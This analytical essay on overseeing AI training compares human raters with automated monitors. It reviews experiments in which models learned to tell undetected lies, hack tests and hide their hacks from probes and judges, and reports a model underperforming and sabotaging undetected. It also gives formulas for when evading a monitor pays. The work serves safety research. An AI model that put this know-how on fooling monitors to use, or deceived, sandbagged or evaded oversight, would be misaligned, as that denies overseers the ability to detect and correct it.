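Baker and colleagues' filter was a mild version of this test for monitors. Cheating stayed low when they filtered the model's attempts but not when they trained the model with the penalty, so selection alone did not reproduce the result, and the model itself had to change. However, with at most 32 attempts per task, the filter applied far less selection than a training run does.

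Researchers could test for something closer to intent by changing the overseer. They would train a model against one overseer, describe a second one with different weaknesses to it, and see whether the model changed its behaviour to exploit those weaknesses without further training. A model that had only acquired habits would behave as before. Success against the new overseer would not be enough evidence by itself, because two overseers can share the same errors, as the reward model and the raters did.

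What the model knows also matters. On this point, the monitor experiment is closer to the stronger reading, because the unpenalised model wrote out its plans to hack, whereas the question-answering model was usually guessing. But a plan to cheat on a test doesn't show that the model also planned to deceive whoever reads its reasoning. Showing that would require evidence that the model chose what to write based on what it expected the monitor to do.

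If manipulation takes skill, more capable policies should open up a wider gap between proxy and truth, possibly quite suddenly. Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap for their two policies, one five times the size of the other, which is what they would expect if neither was manipulating anything. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend. *Embedded Agency* also gives a reason to be cautious about reassuring results from weak models or early training. It argues that adversarial failures tend to be the last of the four kinds of Goodhart failure to appear as optimisation gets stronger, partly because an adversary would have a reason to hold back until testing was over.

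## What decides whether training against a detector teaches honesty or evasion?

Baker and colleagues used one monitor, one penalty and one training method, so their experiment can't show which of these led the model to conceal its hacks. Later experiments varied the conditions, and some models learned to evade the monitor while others became more honest.

### A lie detector inside preference training

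*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) considers a developer with two groups of labellers. The cheap labellers don't notice lies and tend to prefer them to the truth. The expensive labellers recognise and reject lies, but having them check every answer would cost too much. So the developer has them check a small sample, trains a lie detector on it, and runs the detector on the remaining answers. Any answer it flags goes to an expensive labeller.

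The researchers tested this on 65,000 examples written by language models. Each example has background facts, a user's question and two answers, one of which contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the lie denies it.

A fixed rule, rather than human labellers, gave 2 points to a lie that the detector missed, 1 point to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie that it caught. The researchers turned these points into preferences with the same sigmoid formula that developers use to fit reward models. An undetected lie therefore beat the truth 73% of the time. The paper gives a detected lie about a 5% chance of beating the truth, although the 2-point gap between them implies 12%.

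The detector was a simple classifier that read the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Its recall was about 68% at a false alarm rate of 0.1% and about 91% at 1%. Recall above 99% required a false alarm rate of more than 10%.

If c is the detector's recall, a lie earns on average:

−1 × c + 2 × (1 − c) = 2 − 3c

A truthful answer always gets a reward of 1, so lying has a lower average reward once the detector's recall exceeds one third. If training responded only to average reward, a fairly poor detector would be enough to make a model honest.

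### Why the average payoff was a poor guide

The results depended heavily on which of two methods the researchers used to train the model. With group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, a reward model fitted to the labels scored them, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learned from existing pairs of winning and losing answers and wrote nothing during training.

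| Training method | Detector's recall when labelling | Share of the model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

These figures come from 100 prompts per model. For comparison, Llama 3.1 lied on about 22% of prompts before this training. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so a difference of a few points means little.

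With GRPO, the models switched abruptly from honesty to deception. They lied on more than 85% of prompts once the detector's recall fell below about 75%, although an appendix puts the turning point nearer 60%. When the detector caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, the average one would have earned about 0.3 points, far less than the truth. But the model had learned to write its own lies, which the detector rarely flagged, and each unflagged lie earned 2 points.

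A less reassuring explanation for honesty at high recall is that lies the detector misses were so rare in the labelled data that the reward model had trouble learning to recognise them. Telling such lies is still the behaviour with the highest reward, even at 95% recall, but the reward model gave the model little reason to do so. When the researchers gave the reward model the exact points for each answer, and not just the preferences, the recall needed for training to produce an honest model rose from about 60% to about 75%.

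Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's ability to recognise undetected lies fully explains how often the trained model lies. When the detector's recall fell from 88% to 70%, the reward model's success at recognising these lies rose only from about 35% to 55%, while the trained model's rate of lying rose from about 25% to 90%.

It is unclear what would happen with larger models. Detectors work slightly better on them, with an AUROC of 98.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 99.5% for one with 70 billion. But larger reward models may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. Training runs on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

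### Less exploration and a stronger pull towards the starting model

With DPO, models lied on fewer than 25% of prompts at realistic levels of recall, and the rate rose gradually as recall fell. Both methods started from the same labelled answers, but only GRPO let the model try many answers and learn which ones scored well. The DPO models lied roughly as often as the labels favoured lies, which suggests they had learned little about the detector's particular weaknesses. Developers can't simply switch to DPO, though, because methods that let a model learn from its own attempts usually produce better models.

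The strength of the drift penalty, β, also mattered. When the detector had about 70% recall and β was below 0.05, models trained with GRPO told undetected lies on about 90% of prompts. Larger values of β reduced deception towards zero. At about 90% recall, β had a much weaker effect, and with DPO it had no significant effect.

The penalty helped because the starting model was mostly honest, so staying close to it meant staying honest. It would not help if the starting model were already deceptive. Cundy and Gleave also question whether large values of β are practical, since developers of reasoning models use smaller and smaller ones. Cundy and Gleave's default was 0.1 and Wong and colleagues used 0.001, but the rewards in the two studies are on different scales.

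### Why developers might use the detector anyway

Sending random answers to the expensive labellers, instead of using a detector to choose them, works badly when lies are rare. In an example based on the paper's figures, 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector trained on 300 of them has 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. Finding those 300 lies takes about 3,000 checks by these labellers, and reviewing everything the detector flags takes another 15,000.

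If the developer made the same 18,000 checks at random, they would catch only 15% of lies. The average lie would then earn 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 points, more than the truth. (The paper gives 1.475, which doesn't match its formula.) With the detector, the average lie would earn −0.4. That advantage assumes the model doesn't adapt to the detector, but it did adapt in the GRPO runs with low recall.

The researchers also tried a cheaper scheme that skipped the review and treated every flag as proof of a lie. Results were similar at recall between 50% and 90%, but deception increased again above 90%, where false alarms were common. The researchers suggest that the false alarms gave the reward model more information about how the detector behaved. They describe these results as preliminary.

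Evasion was often incomplete. Many lies from the model trained at 57% recall still scored higher on the detector than truthful answers, though below the threshold used in training. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of the labelling process to check whether the model has adapted.

The experiment left out several difficulties a developer would face. The detector learned from the same kind of examples it later labelled. The expensive labellers never made mistakes, which is a greater advantage than giving a reward model all the relevant information. The dataset also had no measure of how useful an answer was, so the experiment can't show whether honesty made answers less useful.

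### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Wong and colleagues included monitors in the reward and gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, three opportunities to hack. In the coding task, the model could replace the function that tested its program. In the medical task, patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time, and the model earned half marks for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. In the biography task, the reward gave double weight to the number of facts, and the model learned to invent them.

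Most of the experiments used the coding task, with ten runs per condition, each with a different random seed. A run counted as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers or if the model's answers became nearly useless. Without a monitor, all ten runs met this definition. Most still did when the researchers added a penalty based on either a probe or a judge.

The researchers then simulated monitors by taking perfect labels of which attempts were hacks and flipping some at random. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat the real ones at both suppressing hacking and improving the model's coding. Before training, the real monitors had been 86% accurate (the judge) and 76% accurate (the probe).

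The rewards help explain these results. A program that passes the tests earns 3 points, plus 0.5 for compiling, so a successful hack earns 3.5. The standard penalty for a flag is 3. If the monitor catches a share q of hacks, then:

average reward for hacking = 3.5 − 3q

With q at 0.9, hacking earns 0.8. At the stage when hacking usually took off, the model solved about 35% of problems honestly. A monitor with 90% accuracy also wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, so if every program compiles:

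average reward for an honest attempt = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work yields more reward than hacking when the detector has 90% recall, but hacking yields more once recall falls below 75%. For a simulated monitor, the threshold is higher, at 82.5% accuracy, because its false alarms increase as its recall falls.

When the penalty equals the reward for passing, the comparison reduces to a simple rule. Hacking pays more whenever:

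recall − false alarm rate < share of problems the model can't solve honestly

Here the right-hand side is 65%. On test data from before training, the judge had a recall of 67% and a false alarm rate of 3.5%, a gap of about 64 points. The probe's gap was about 41 points. Both are below 65, so neither monitor made honest work more rewarding than dishonest work, even before the model had adapted to it. Their accuracy figures alone would not show this.

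The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy had a gap of 40 points, too small to make honesty the more rewarding strategy. The judge started with a much larger gap but did no better. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the pattern in the judge's errors. A simulated monitor's errors are random, so a model can't learn to exploit them, and the monitor stays as accurate as it was at the start. The judge repeatedly made the same kinds of mistake, and training favoured outputs that triggered them. In the three runs the researchers checked most closely, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%.

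Hacks also contained more explanatory text when the model was trained against a judge. This is similar to the case of the human raters who approved wrong answers because the arguments for them sounded right.

### Judges that took no part in the training

Outputs that mislead the training judge can also mislead judges that weren't used in training. Wong and colleagues gave outputs from those three runs to three other language models, whose accuracy fell almost as much as the training judge's, by 34%, 33% and 30%. The estimates are rough because there were so few runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the smallest drop is 12% to 48%.

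The model had received no feedback from these judges, so they must have shared some of the training judge's weaknesses. Those shared weaknesses can explain the result without assuming that the model had a general aim of avoiding detection. They also limit what a developer gains by keeping a separate monitor out of training, because that monitor is useful only where its errors differ from those of the monitor used in the reward. The researchers note that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better.

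Stronger judges helped when they supplied the penalty during training. Models trained against GLM 5.1 ended up solving 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against the smaller Qwen3 235B. Before training, both judges had about 85% accuracy and 67% recall, so a test on a fixed set of outputs couldn't predict which would hold up better once the model began to adapt. Letting the judges reason before giving a score improved Qwen3's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM's.

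### How strong should the penalty be?

Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points, as well as penalties proportional to the monitor's score. The 1.5-point penalty did nothing to stop the hacking, and models didn't need to evade the monitor. Even if the monitor caught every hack, a hack would still earn 2 points, compared with 1.55 for honest work.

A penalty of 6 halves the gap needed between recall and false alarms, from 65 points to 32.5. Stronger penalties reduced hacking, but combining the largest one with a penalty proportional to the probe's score caused 40% of runs to degenerate into answers that avoided the penalty without solving anything. The monitor's verdict made up so much of the reward that the model had little incentive to solve the problems.

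A probe can also become less reliable without any sign of this in the model's answers. To measure this, the researchers ran the probe on the same text using the trained model's activations and then the original model's, and compared the scores. The probe's scores tended to fall more when the monitor made up a larger share of the reward, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.24). The correlation between that share and hacking was stronger (r = −0.65).

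Training that removes a probe's false alarms can also lower its recall. In one run with a sensitive probe, the model never took up hacking, so every flag was a false alarm. Training gradually reduced those flags to almost none, but the probe's recall on a set of known hacks fell from 89% to 48%. The developer would have seen an honest model and almost no flags, but the probe would have missed about half of any later hacks of that kind.

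More specialised probes had a similar problem. The researchers trained one on hacks from three earlier runs of the same coding task. It suppressed hacking both when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. It stayed reliable in the repeated runs, but in the new runs its scores fell about as much as a general probe's. Developers of large models can rarely afford to repeat a whole training run to keep a probe reliable.

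### Dropping flagged attempts

When a developer drops flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them, the model learns nothing from them. Doing this with a probe kept the monitor reliable, but the models still learned hacks that the probe missed. Dropping flagged attempts brought no benefit when the detector was a judge.

Even when the researchers used perfect labels to drop every hack from the training data, four of ten runs ended up hacking. The labels counted an attempt as a hack only if the model had replaced the test function and its program was also wrong. A correct program with a replaced test function stayed in the data and earned full reward, so the habit of replacing tests could spread. Dropping the hacks also only kept training from reinforcing them, whereas a penalty would have actively discouraged them.

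The researchers therefore advise combining this method with a more sensitive monitor, which would remove many of these borderline attempts along with some honest ones.

### Easier problems

Models are most likely to hack when they have little chance of succeeding honestly. The researchers built three sets of coding problems, which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. With no monitor, the model hacked in every run on the hardest set but in only 60% of runs on the easiest. On the easiest set, hacking also started about 70 steps later on average, in runs that normally lasted 400 steps. Doubling the length of those runs made little difference to how many led to hacking, so the later start doesn't fully explain the lower rate.

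Without a monitor, a successful hack always gets at least as much reward as an honest attempt, so the rewards can't fully explain why some runs avoided hacking. But the size of the difference also matters, because GRPO scores attempts relative to one another. A hack's reward is on average 2.4 points higher than an honest attempt's when the model solves 20% of problems, and about 1.5 points higher when it solves 49%. On easier problems, honest successes are common enough to compete with the first hacks while the model is still learning.

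A monitor also doesn't need to be as accurate when the problems are easier. With a penalty of 3, its recall must exceed its false alarm rate by more than 80 points if the model solves 20% of problems, but by more than only 51 points if it solves 49%. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the penalty helped early in training and failed later. Under the break-even rule, one way this could happen is for recall to fall faster than the model's honest success rate rises.

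### Did the improvements carry over?

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced the hardest problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or a probe that dropped flagged attempts.

| Task | Monitor | Change in hacking compared with no monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Improved judge | −23.2 points |
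| Medical advice | Improved probe | −22.4 points |
| Biographies | Improved judge | −86.2 points |
| Biographies | Improved probe | About −9 points |

In both medical results, hacking fell to the rate of models trained without the flawed reward. The improved judge fully suppressed hacking in the biographies, but an answer counted as a hack there only if it gave many facts and the reference text supported fewer than 20% of them. Even with that judge, the reference text supported only about a third of the model's claims on average, compared with about half for models trained without the flawed reward. The biography probe did poorly because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during training, compared with 68% of those in its test data.

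The successful medical probe had 75% recall and a 48% false alarm rate in tests, so it dropped nearly half of the honest answers. That many false alarms would make it useless for alerting staff, but it can still work as a training filter when there are plenty of answers to learn from. The researchers set its threshold partly using examples from the task itself, which a developer facing an unknown hack would not have.

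These results all come from one small model, with hacks that the researchers already understood and could label reliably. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the results don't show how the same changes would affect a monitor that reads reasoning.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Another approach leaves the monitor's verdict unchanged and changes the model's other rewards. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues reward a model when its reasoning is informative about its output, as measured by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

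For each prompt x, the model writes several pieces of reasoning and an output after each. The reward for a piece of reasoning z and its output o is roughly:

log π(o | x, z) − log[average of π(o | x, z′) over all the reasoning z′ written for x]

If an output has an 80% probability given its own reasoning but only 20% on average across the group's reasoning, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If the output is equally likely whichever reasoning comes before it, the reward is zero. The reward is also divided by the output's length so that long outputs have no advantage.

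This reward discourages a model from describing an honest solution in its reasoning and then outputting a hack, as long as a hack is unlikely to follow from such reasoning. It needs no labels or monitor, so it doesn't reinforce any particular monitor's mistakes. Anwar and colleagues report that adding it prevented models from concealing hacks, even when a monitor's verdict was also part of the reward.

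Informative reasoning is still not necessarily useful to a monitor. Let Y be whether an output is misbehaviour, and I the mutual information given the prompt. Then:

I(output; reasoning) = I(Y; reasoning) + I(output; reasoning, given Y)

The reward increases the total, but only the first term helps to detect misbehaviour. A model's reasoning might determine every variable name in a program without revealing whether the program cheats. The paper also proves that reading the reasoning can raise even a perfect monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y; reasoning)). Reading the reasoning therefore can't help a monitor unless the reasoning and output share some mutual information, but no amount of mutual information guarantees that it will help. A real monitor can also misread the reasoning, or fail to recognise misbehaviour even when it knows exactly what the output will be.

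### Repairing a model that already conceals its hacks

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, apply the same idea in a separate stage of training, after the damage is done. They cap the reward for reasoning that is already among the most informative, so that training concentrates on less informative reasoning. They also limit how far the model can change the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning. Otherwise, the model could increase its reward by developing a private code that linked reasoning to outputs but meant nothing to a monitor.

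One test started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained to pass visible coding tests while avoiding a monitor's flags. Hidden tests showed which programs were real solutions.

| Model | Attempts that hacked | Attempts that solved the task | Monitor recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired, no limit on changes | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
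| Repaired, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The version without the limit hacked least and had the highest recall, but about two-thirds of its attempts were neither hacks nor solutions. The limited version was much more useful. Based on average figures, its undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all attempts to 17%. Most of that drop came from less hacking, since undetected hacks would still have fallen to about 26% if recall had stayed at 1.4%. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

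Detection improved more in a second test. The researchers trained a customer-support model on invented documents that led it to deny product defects and make its reasoning less revealing. After the repair, the model denied defects in 24.5% of conversations about defective products, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those denials, up from 39.5%. Undetected denials therefore fell from about 34% of those conversations to less than 2%.

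The method also helped models that nobody had trained to conceal anything. On three safety benchmarks, two monitors became better at predicting from a model's partial reasoning whether its answer would be unsafe. But in some other tests, the reasoning became much longer, which makes a model more expensive to run. When the researchers repaired a model they had previously trained to reason briefly, they recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on one set of science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On a set of mathematics problems, they recovered only 24%.

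In both repair tests, the models' behaviour changed along with their reasoning, so the higher recall was measured on a smaller and possibly different set of hacks or denials. Anwar and colleagues have not established how much a developer can improve monitorability without also changing behaviour. They deliberately created the concealment in both tests. It is unknown whether the repair works on concealment that arises naturally in stronger models, or whether it lasts if a developer resumes training with a monitor's penalty.

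## Where does the analogy between raters and monitors break down?

In RLHF, developers train a model to win approval. When they add a monitor to the reward, they usually train the model to do something else, such as passing tests, and take reward away when the monitor objects. Leaving out the penalty for drift, the two rewards are:

RLHF: reward = predicted approval

Monitored training: reward = task reward − penalty × flag

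Predicted approval is the entire reward in RLHF, but the monitor's term is only part of the reward it belongs to. Without that term, training would still reward the model for passing the tests, including with hacks.

### Where the temptation comes from

The task reward favors hacks because honest attempts often fail and earn nothing. A model trained on human ratings gets no separate reward for being wrong. If it could find the right answer and argue for it just as well, it would usually earn at least as much approval.

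But raters themselves create an incentive to mislead when they barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 80% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Raising accuracy by ten points would raise approval by only one point. Making the wrong answers convincing enough for raters to approve 75% of them would raise it by 2.5 points. In this example, the incentive comes from the raters' poor judgement. With a monitor, the incentive to misbehave comes from the task, and the monitor's errors determine how much of it remains after the penalty.

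Developers who use a monitor can therefore also repair the task, as Baker and colleagues did when they fixed the bugs behind two widespread hacks. Developers who rely on ratings have to improve the ratings, for example by giving raters more time or information.

The separate task reward also makes experiments on monitors easier to interpret. Researchers can train on the same tasks without the monitor's penalty and attribute any difference to the monitor. The 2024 rater study had no equivalent run, because removing the ratings would have left no reward to train on. It used the oracle reward instead. On the reading questions, that change also removed any reward for arguing well.

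This contrast is weaker in commercial training, where ratings can be one of several reward signals, as they were in the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic.

### Keeping the overseer out of training

A developer can run a monitor without letting its verdicts affect the model, whereas in RLHF the model learns from the ratings.

OpenAI now recommends a partial separation between grading and monitoring. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one accompanying guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade chain-of-thought monitoring. The guideline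 is a precaution, so it doesn't add evidence about how much harm comes from letting graders see that reasoning.

The same guidelines advise developers to tune graders to penalise attempts to hack the testing environment. OpenAI therefore keeps oversight in the reward and excludes only the reasoning from it. Penalising outputs can still indirectly make the reasoning less revealing.

Baker and colleagues describe other indirect ways that training can put pressure on the chain of thought. A developer might penalise long reasoning to save money, and a model might respond by doing more of its reasoning in its activations. Or a developer might show users a summary of the reasoning and ask which of two outputs they prefer. If the summary influences their choice, training on their ratings also shapes the chain of thought, and a model that learns to mislead raters this way could also learn to mislead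 a monitor that reads its reasoning.

A monitor can influence which model a developer keeps even if its scores are never part of the reward. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. If a poor score leads the company to change its methods and train again, it is more likely to keep models that score well.

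Selecting among finished models by their monitor scores is much weaker than training on the monitor's verdict. Choosing the best of ten models uses ten scores. In the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, a full training run had 400 steps of 256 outputs each, so the monitor could influence the reward on 102,400 outputs. Being able to keep a monitor out of the reward is therefore an advantage, even if the separation is imperfect.

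Developers can also keep some people out of RLHF, as the 2024 study did with its raters, and could use them to check a model that had learned from other people's ratings. But for qualities such as tone or tact, any standard for checking the ratings depends at least partly on human judgement.

### What the overseer can read

A rater normally sees only a finished answer, but a monitor may also read the reasoning that led to it. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, access to the reasoning raised the monitor's recall on two known hacks from 60% to 95%.

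Reading a model's reasoning matters most when the question is about intent. A monitor may need to know whether a poor result was deliberate, while a rater who checks an answer needs to know only whether it is right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of a model that underperforms on safety research. Its actions may look the same whether it is sandbagging or lacks the ability, but its reasoning could show which is true.

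Access to a model's reasoning helps a monitor only if the reasoning contains the evidence and the monitor can understand it. Baker and colleagues call reasoning faithful with respect to some behaviour if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that behaviour, and legible if the monitor can understand it. Reasoning in French could be faithful but useless to a monitor that reads only English. If one monitor fails and another succeeds on the same reasoning, the evidence was there but the first monitor couldn't use it. If every monitor fails, the developer can't tell whether the reasoning lacked the evidence or the monitors couldn't understand it.

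Human raters can miss errors because the work is illegible or because they don't read all of it. In the 2024 study, some wrong programs were too tangled for raters to follow. A rater with three minutes may also never reach the relevant part of a long passage.

Some monitors have no more access than a rater does. Wong and colleagues' judge read only outputs, so it resembles a human rater more closely than Baker and colleagues' monitor, which read only the reasoning.

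Probes have no human counterpart. A rater judges the words of an answer, while a probe reads the model's activations. Training changes those activations, so a probe can score the same words differently before and after training. Wong and colleagues found that, in every run with a probe penalty, hacking became dominant before changes in the activations made the probe less reliable. Developers have to keep the original model to measure those changes.

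### Speed, cost and combining overseers

Monitors can judge far more work than people can. Raters in the 2024 study had ten minutes for each program. At that pace, rating the 102,400 outputs from just one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs with a small model would take one person about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

OpenAI's system covers much more than a sample. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the system included classifiers that examined a model's activations at every token. Monitoring increased the compute used for the inference it covered by an estimated 20%. If the automated investigators raised a concern, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes.

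In October OpenAI described a series of checks, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises. Inexpensive probes screen first, and OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if that causes some false alarms. A language model then reviews what the probes flag, and an investigating agent examines anything the reviewer finds suspicious. Frontier training runs and the work of OpenAI's internal coding agents go straight to the reviewer.

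The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, so any single incident the probes miss has a 5% chance of being reviewed. This makes random checks poor at catching rare events, but they are good at exposing repeated behavior. If the probes miss 60 incidents of the same kind, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

The gain from combining monitors depends on how much their errors overlap. Take two monitors that each catch 80% of misbehaviour:

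| Rule for combining them | Recall if their errors are independent | Recall if they miss the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either one flags | 96% | 80% |
| Act only if both flag | 64% | 80% |

The more sensitive rule also produces more false alarms. Successive reviews filter out some of these, but each review is another chance to dismiss a real incident.

Adding or replacing monitors helps less when the monitors share weaknesses. Wong and colleagues' outside judges shared weaknesses with the judge used in the reward.

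An automated monitor's speed can also work against the developer, because during training the model receives thousands of verdicts from a single monitor with consistent tendencies. Human raters disagree with each other more, and random errors, like those of Wong and colleagues' simulated monitors, are harder to exploit than systematic ones. But raters also share many tastes and blind spots, and a reward model trained on their ratings learns what they have in common.

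People also notice things nobody asked them to look for, as some of OpenAI's testers did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. An investigating agent might do the same, but a probe trained on known kinds of misbehaviour is less likely to.

### Errors that carry over to another overseer

In the 2024 study, software oversaw the model during training and people evaluated it afterward, so the misleading behavior had to transfer from one overseer to the other. Baker and colleagues' experiment required no such transfer, because the monitor whose recall collapsed was also part of the reward.

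| Experiment | Overseer that set or reduced the reward | Overseer that judged the results |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 rater study | A reward model or two easy tests | 45 paid people |
| Baker and colleagues, penalty on reasoning | GPT-4o | The same monitor |
| Wong and colleagues, penalty from a judge | One language model | That model and three others |

A collapse is less surprising when the model is trained directly against the monitor, because the model receives feedback on that monitor's errors and everything it learns about them is relevant to the test. When a different judge is used for the test, only what the model has learned about errors common to both judges carries over.

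For this reason, the near-zero recall in Baker and colleagues' experiment and the 18- to 24-point rises in the rater false positive rate measure different things, so they don't show that monitors are easier to mislead than people. A fairer comparison would train one model directly on people's verdicts and another on a monitor's, using the same tasks. The closest experiments to the human half of this comparison used simulated users, who may be easier to exploit than real ones.

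The rater result is more impressive because the misleading behavior had to carry over to human raters, but the easy tests in the programming task and the training faults in the reading task limit what we can conclude from it about ordinary RLHF.

The direct case still matters in practice, because a developer who puts a monitor in the reward will often use its flags to judge whether training worked. That developer needs to know how well the monitor works after the model has been trained against it. A developer who keeps the monitor out of the reward needs to know how much of the evasion learned in training carries over to it. The rater study and Wong and colleagues' outside judges are the better comparison for that question.

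### Persuading a reader and controlling one's reasoning

To win over a rater, a model usually has to put something convincing in its answer, whereas to conceal its intent from a chain-of-thought monitor, it has to leave that intent out of its reasoning and still complete the task. These may be different abilities, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with OpenAI, measures the second ability. Its test, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks that pair questions from existing benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

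OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that all 13 models in the study scored low, from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. On tasks such as reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome", Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time, according to the study's conference abstract. Models followed instructions about their outputs more reliably than instructions about their reasoning.

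Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell when models reasoned for longer and when they had more reinforcement learning. One open 7-billion-parameter model's score dropped by more than a factor of ten during that training. Telling models they were being monitored raised their scores slightly.

These results are evidence that the two cases differ. When asked, models in early 2026 could write persuasive text but could seldom control their reasoning. However, the study did not test the effect of training against a monitor, and it used user instructions as a substitute for a model's own motive to conceal something.

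In an online discussion of the results, Chen and colleagues hypothesized that earlier Claude models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, may have scored higher because their developer had put pressure on their chains of thought during training. They suggested that more recent Claude models may have scored lower because they were trained without that pressure and with more reinforcement learning.

A model's low control over its reasoning also does little to stop it from learning to hide misbehavior when training penalizes reasoning that the monitor flags. Baker and colleagues' model learned to conceal its hacks in 2025, when it was already behind OpenAI's best model. Once it produced some reasoning that the monitor flagged less often, training could make such reasoning more common, so the model didn't have to follow an instruction to hide anything. OpenAI warned that low control would not guarantee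 monitorability, partly because direct pressure on the reasoning could still make it harder to monitor.

The same applies to persuasion. A model can learn convincing habits from rewards even if it cannot plan how to convince a particular person. Differences in what models can do on request are therefore weak evidence of what training can teach them, although they matter a great deal for what a model might do on its own initiative.

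### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Newer models soon showed more control over their reasoning. OpenAI ran the same test on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and compared chains of thought of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. Among those with 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The system card reports increases for all eight types of instruction.

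OpenAI also tested Astra while directly encouraging it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform undetected and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks undetected. Monitors that had access to its actions did much better than those that had access only to its reasoning. In one set of sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught almost all of the successful attempts. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so the risk may largely be limited to tasks it can do without writing its reasoning down.

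Most of these results are about ability, and a model that evades a monitor when told to may not do so otherwise. In some cases, though, Astra tried to evade monitoring after learning only that a monitor was present, which OpenAI did not see with Sol. That suggests some tendency to evade as well as an ability, but it doesn't establish how the tendency arose or how often it would appear in ordinary use.

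Monitorability also fell when OpenAI did nothing to encourage evasion. The company used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and gave it three levels of access:

| What the monitor read | Astra's monitorability compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was longer |
| Actions and outputs | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

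Most of the drop for the chain of thought occurred because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. On a few tests, its reasoning was less informative even at the same length. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that shorter reasoning would give monitors less information, although they had not yet seen this cause a problem.

The change has several possible causes. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the chain of thought. If that is right, Astra is not a large-scale repeat of Baker and colleagues' experiment. Indirect pressure is still possible, because training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions, according to the system card. Penalties on actions can affect reasoning, but OpenAI has not reported an experiment that isolates their contribution to the change.

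Reinforcement learning played some part, because Astra's control over its reasoning rose during that training. Chen and colleagues found the opposite in the small open model, so more reinforcement learning does not always have the same effect. OpenAI also found that control rose along with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks Astra can complete this way may have become about ten times longer. A model that needs its written reasoning less can shorten it, or use it for something else, without losing much performance. This could explain Astra's greater control even if no monitor was part of the reward.

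Astra's design is another possible explanation. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed, mainly because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They weren't necessarily claiming that it had made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain the increase in control, but it does not say the same about the shorter reasoning.

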